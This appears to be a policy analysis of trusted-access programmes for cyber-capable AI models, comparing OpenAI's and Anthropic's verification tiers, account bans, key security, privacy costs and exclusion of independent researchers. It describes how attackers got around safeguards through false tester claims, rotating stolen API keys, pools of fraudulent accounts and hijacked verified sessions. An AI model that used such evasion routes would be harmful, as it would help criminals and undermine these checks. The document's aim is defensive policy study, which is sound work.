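Blue access removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves its trained refusals in place, and those refusals stopped nearly every request in the test. For the riskiest requests, proving one's identity made almost no difference unless it also gave access to a differently trained model. The test provides little evidence of how much Blue helps with the defensive work it is meant for.

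Some limits apply even to approved users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) listed stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems among the activities its safeguards would still block. The limit on attacking other people's systems is hard to enforce, because an identity check can establish that someone is a professional tester but not that a particular hospital has hired them.

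### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three, which it describes in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, developing attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
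| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants also need evidence that they do red-team work. A testing firm could show an accreditation, for example, while a company's own team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government.

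Anthropic includes its Mythos models in all three tiers and adjusts the safeguards for each. An independent researcher can therefore use Claude Mythos 5.2 for defensive work with fewer blocks, whereas OpenAI doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra for individuals. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent in every tier. Cycode, a security company in the programme, says that developing ransomware also remains prohibited.

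Under these rules, GTG-2002, who falsely claimed to be an authorised tester, would have needed documents to support the claim. But some criminals could supply them. The South Korean suspect had worked as a penetration tester for three years. One attacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report had broken into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have also earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them. Anthropic invites people who earn such rewards, among others, to apply for Defense Access. Verification may still deter such criminals, because police could trace a crime to a named customer.

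The effect of a check depends on how many people of each kind it lets through:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{a_c}{a_d}$$

Here "odds" means the odds that an applicant is a criminal, $a_c$ is the share of criminals the company approves, and $a_d$ is the share of defenders it approves. As an invented example, suppose one applicant in 20 is a criminal, and the company approves 9% of criminals and 90% of defenders. The odds fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 190, so criminals make up about 0.5% of approved users instead of 5%. The company also turns away a tenth of the defenders. This assumes that the person who passed the check is the one who uses the account.

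### Banning accounts before their first request

Companies also check accounts whose owners never apply for anything. On 22 October 2024, a North Korean group created four Claude accounts. The group was behind "Contagious Interview", a campaign that uses fake job offers to infect software developers' computers. Anthropic's automated checks banned two immediately, and the group abandoned the other two. None of the four had sent a request, so there was nothing yet for a filter to check or the model to refuse.

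The group had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already linked to North Korea. The same check would probably miss a new group, or an old one that had changed its addresses. The bans may have kept the group from doing worse with Claude's help, but the campaign continued. According to outside research that Anthropic cites, the group went on to develop new malware and compromise more than 140 victims.

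### Stolen keys and resold access

Software that uses Claude through the developer interface identifies itself with an access key, a secret code that works much like a password. According to Anthropic, a thief who steals a key can sell it, use computing power at the customer's expense, and hide their identity, because the requests appear to come from the customer.

The French-speaking hacktivist who exploited the WordPress flaw ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The campaign reached the internal systems of at least 14 of its 42 targets. In another case, attackers linked to ShinyHunters used a single stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

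Checking the customer's identity doesn't stop someone from using a stolen key, because the customer is genuine. Closing the account also cuts off the victim of the theft. Protecting the key matters more. Anthropic's verification programme already requires Defense Access users to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will ban them from using long-lived keys. A seven-day limit could have cut the three-week misuse to one week, unless the attackers were still inside the customer's systems and could steal the replacement. But the rule covers only customers in the programme.

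Fraudulent resellers also use stolen keys to sell access to people Anthropic would reject or has already banned. Anthropic then has little idea who is writing the requests. Banning the accounts may only move the traffic elsewhere. Anthropic says that Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly switched to another pool of accounts after Anthropic banned them. The operator of the Bangladeshi fake-news livestreams rotated through 29 accounts. Anthropic tries to counter this by tracing accounts to the organisation behind them and learning to recognise how a banned operator behaves.

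Criminals can get around identity checks. The same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked people into completing genuine identity checks for other online services, then took over their verified sessions. Criminals could try the same against an AI company.

Restricted access has had some success, though. The same criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Anthropic also found no hacking operations that used its Fable or Mythos models. But the report covers activity only up to August 2026, when Fable had strict filters and few people had access to Mythos. Anthropic opened Mythos to verified individuals in October, so the report can't show how well the new arrangement works.

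OpenAI states in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". They also don't apply to anyone running an open-weight model, which needs no account.

### Privacy

Applicants give up some privacy. They hand over identity documents and usually have to let the company keep records of their work. Anthropic requires data retention by default so it can look for misuse, and its staff may review conversations that its automated systems flag. These records could include weaknesses that a defender hasn't fixed yet, which would be very useful to a thief.

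Without records, however, a company would struggle to notice that an approved tester had started extorting people, or that someone had stolen the tester's key. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) similarly warns that customers who want OpenAI to keep none of their data may not get access to its more permissive models. Anthropic makes some exceptions, and plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. That would reduce the risk of one large theft from Anthropic, but would do little to help an independent researcher with a personal account.

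### Who gets left out

Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tiers at either company, however skilled they are. A freelancer hired to test a business's network may do the same work as an employee of a large testing firm but get more refusals. Anthropic has a route for small firms without a major accreditation, but a person working alone can't use it because it requires two testers with recognised certifications, as well as a business registration at least a year old.

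A paid plan and a security key are also harder to afford in poorer countries. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overrule a failed identity check or explain why it failed. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing Anthropic's check immediately but failing OpenAI's, with no way to appeal. This is one person's account, but OpenAI's rules make such an outcome possible.

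Where an applicant lives or works can count against them too. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organisation's legal environment, and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, among the reasons for rejecting it. The concern is reasonable, since a government could order a local security firm to use its account for other purposes. But a firm can't remove that risk by behaving well, and its customers still need protection from ransomware.

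Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people can benefit from their cybersecurity models without using them directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a user who receives only a suggested repair or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model than one who can give it instructions. It also announces $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which anyone can use and adapt. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which approved security firms use the models on their customers' behalf.

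Funding open-source software is the stronger response, because a clinic in a poor country benefits when someone repairs the free software it runs, even if nobody there has heard of the programme. Working through security firms mostly helps organisations that can afford to hire one. Neither approach helps an independent researcher investigate a problem that the companies and their partners have overlooked.

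### Power over access

These programmes let a few companies decide who may use some of the best defensive tools. OpenAI says it does not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and favours objective criteria that it can increasingly apply automatically. Yet it also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which is a matter of judgement. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

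The US government takes part in Specialized reviews. It has relevant expertise and good reason to care who can attack a power grid, but a foreign grid operator may not want its tools to depend on US approval. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, including some abroad. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that an earlier programme for critical infrastructure added about 150 organisations in 15 countries. The programme's members will move into the Specialized tier, but that expansion did not include most countries.

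The companies have a good case for some restrictions, since the alternatives are to give attackers the same tools or to refuse everyone. But that doesn't justify refusing applicants without explanation. An independent appeals process and published rejection rates by country would make it easier to tell whether the companies are excluding dangerous applicants or just those who are hard to verify.

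### Whether this could work for misinformation

Verification suits cybersecurity because relatively few people need the most dangerous help, and many of them can prove what they do. But almost anyone may have a good reason to write about politics, so a chatbot that reserved persuasive articles for accredited journalists would turn away campaigners, students and people complaining about their local council. Where the government issues press credentials, it would also turn away many of the government's critics.

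Some propagandists would pass such checks. The people who used Claude to write for Russian state media included a former editor-in-chief and a current employee of a state-owned outlet, so they had real journalistic credentials. The LKM agency and the Turkish company behind the Malaysian election platform were real businesses. The Turkish company presented its platform as a tool against disinformation and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator. Anthropic found no evidence that it succeeded, but such a contract would have strengthened an application for trusted access.

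Checking identity could help in the narrower case where a person wants to speak for an institution. If asked for a notice that a hospital has closed its emergency department, a chatbot could write it for the hospital's verified account and ask anyone else for a source. Institutions can still lie about themselves, but outsiders would find it harder to impersonate them.

A company could also require customers who generate articles in bulk to register the websites where they publish them. The LKM agency would have had to either expose its network by listing all 70 newspapers or leave some out, which would have given Anthropic a clear reason to close the account once it discovered the omission. An honest publisher could register in a few minutes. The threshold for registration would have to be high enough to spare ordinary writers, and operators could try to stay below it by splitting the work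 among many accounts.

Users' messages can also reveal who they are when their account details don't. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so staff of Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and disguised their location. But they repeatedly named their employers and roles in conversations with Claude.
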